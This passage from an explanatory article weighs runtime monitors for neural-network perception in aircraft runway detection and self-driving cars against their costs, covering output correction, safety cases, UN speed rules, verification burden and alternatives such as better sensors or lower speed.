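| Position and activations | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| Position, activations and input | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors cut the residual hazard almost in half, mostly by rejecting 41% of the images. The detector was still wrong on 17.7% of the images that passed all three, barely less often than on unchecked images. Adding the input monitor to the other two needlessly rejected another 10.8% of the images and made the results on accepted images no more reliable.

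A rejection improves safety only if the system then does something safe. A landing aircraft might find its position another way, or climb away and try again. Dario and colleagues scored each image separately and did not simulate whole landings, so their results don't show how many approaches the monitors would save or interrupt. They also counted a box as wrong if its overlap with the true runway was below an IoU of 0.7, so some of the errors may have been harmless.

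Salvi and colleagues used the same three measures for a car's camera detector, and counted separately the misses that could lead to hitting a stopped car. A neural-network monitor caught about 85% of these hazardous misses, but it also needlessly rejected 77% of all images. Their own monitor, which learns readable rules about weather and image quality, needlessly rejected only 3%. They conclude that it can improve safety with little loss of availability, but its safety gain on the hazardous misses was zero. The test was small, since only about a dozen images contained such a miss.

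### Correcting the detector's output

A monitor could also replace a doubtful reading with a cautious one and let the car keep driving. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, did this for a simulated car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car in front.

To estimate how wrong the detector can be, the researchers first recorded about 5,000 pairs of true positions and detector readings in varied weather. They then trained a second network to take a reading and estimate the range of true positions that could have produced it. For example, a reading of 30 metres to the car in front might mean a true distance of 22 to 34 metres. The controller then acts as if the car were 22 metres away, the most dangerous possibility.

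The car will provably stay safe if three conditions hold. The true position must always lie within the estimated range, the controller must be safe when it knows the true position, and any action that is safe in the most dangerous position must also be safe in all the less dangerous ones.

The team tested 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect information, the car was safe in all of them. With the real detectors, it crashed or left its lane in 45, including every drive in fog or rain. The correction made 33 of these safe, and the corrected drives took 2.8% longer on average than drives with perfect information.

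Miao and colleagues traced the 12 remaining failures to the first condition. A trained network produces the range, and on new data the range contained the true position only 91.2% of the time. The proof is valid, but nobody can guarantee that its main assumption will hold on the next drive. By the earlier formula, the correction caught 73% of the failures, which is more than most monitors catch but still leaves more than a quarter of the risk.

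The method would also be hard to apply to missed pedestrians. When a detector reports nobody, the road may be empty or the detector may have missed someone right in front of the car. A controller that always assumed someone was there would never let the car move, so it would need evidence from another source to rule out a missed person.

### What monitoring adds to testing

Testing ends before the machine encounters most of the conditions it will work in, but a monitor can react to conditions that nobody tested. The runway input monitor rejected every image with heavy noise, although its developers had set its limits using only ordinary training images. In the simulated drive towards a low sun, the monitor detected that a pedestrian had vanished without having to identify glare as the cause.

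A monitor can also help improve the next version of the detector. Ferreira and colleagues recommend storing the frames it flags so that people can label them and developers can use them for retraining. False alarms matter much less here, because a labeller can easily look through 36 flagged frames from an hour's driving, though nobody could check all 36,000. A monitor that raises far too many false alarms to control the brakes may still be very useful for finding near misses. Developers also need to check some unflagged frames to learn about the misses that the monitor doesn't catch.

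These records will help manufacturers comply with the UN rules approved in June 2026. According to UN News, the rules require manufacturers to keep monitoring and reporting how their automated vehicles perform on the road.

Finally, a monitor can enforce the assumptions of a safety case. A miss rate measured in clear weather is weak evidence of the miss rate in fog, so a safety case that relies on it is valid only if something stops the car from driving as usual in fog. Salvi and colleagues found groups of conditions in which their detector was unreliable, such as very dark, low-contrast images of city streets at night. They excluded these conditions from the operational design domain and relied on a monitor to keep the system from operating in them.

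The UN's motorway rules apply the same idea to speed. The car has to check its sensors' detection range continuously and limit its top speed to suit what they can detect in the current conditions. For example, a car that needs half a second to react and plans to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared can drive at 72 km/h and still stop in time if it reliably detects people at 60 metres. If fog reduces that distance to 20 metres, it has to slow to 39 km/h. This limit protects people who are still beyond detection range, and it doesn't depend on an alarm about any particular person.

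### Who checks the monitor?

A monitor that protects people is a safety component, so somebody has to show that it works. Hobbs and colleagues argue that a monitor and its backup are easier to verify than the main controller, because they only have to keep the machine safe, not do its job. Engineers also don't have to repeat the verification each time the main controller changes. This argument is strong for a lidar check that stops a robot when anything is in its way, but much weaker for a monitor that has to recognise people, because such a monitor is as hard to specify as the detector. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that even with a simple monitor, developers need some confidence in the main system.

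Showing that a monitor catches enough misses can take as much testing as the monitor was meant to save. Suppose a detector has a hazardous miss in one of every 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, and the limit is one in two million. The monitor then has to catch 99.5% of the misses. By the 3/*T* rule, showing this at 95% confidence takes about 600 misses, and the monitor must catch all of them. At one miss in 10,000 encounters, collecting 600 takes six million encounters, as many as it would take to show that the detector and monitor together meet the limit by testing them without a failure.

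Developers can collect misses faster by creating them artificially, for instance by deleting people from the detector's output. But most of those people would be easy to see, and a monitor that catches them may still miss people who are hard for both it and the detector to detect. Developers can therefore use artificial misses to check that the alarm and the brakes work, but not to establish the value of *c*.

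A learned monitor also has the detector's main problem, since it may fail on anything unlike its training data. The evidence largely supports this objection. In Salvi's test of general misses, two of the learned monitors did about as well as one that raised alarms at random, and Miao's correction failed when its learned range was wrong. But a monitor can still be useful if it fails on different images from the detector. The body-part monitor, although itself a learned network, caught far more misses than a second person detector did. Checks that need no training, such as looking for lidar reflections where the detector reports an empty road, avoid the training-data problem but have blind spots of their own.

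### Better sensors or lower speed

The money and effort spent on monitoring might do more good elsewhere. Driving more slowly is the strongest alternative, because it works without any alarm. In the earlier example, a car at 50 km/h hits a person who steps out 15 metres ahead even if its detector works perfectly. A monitor could not prevent this collision, because there is no missed detection for it to catch. At 40 km/h, the same car stops in just over 13 metres. If the detector never finds the person, the slower car still hits them less hard. However, a five-kilometre trip takes seven and a half minutes at a steady 40 km/h, compared with six at 50 km/h.

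A better sensor, or one in a different place, can likewise find people who can't be detected in the existing images. When developers already know of a weakness, such as darkness or a blocked view, fixing it is usually better than relying on a monitor to detect it each time. An added sensor can also serve as the monitor's second source if the system compares its results with those from the existing sensors before merging them.

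Monitoring makes the most sense for the risk that remains after those measures, and it can also make them less disruptive. A car that slows only when its view is poor loses less time than one that is always slow, but it needs a monitor to detect when the view is poor. This is easier than detecting that the car has missed a particular person, and a mistake delays the car by a few seconds instead of causing an emergency stop.
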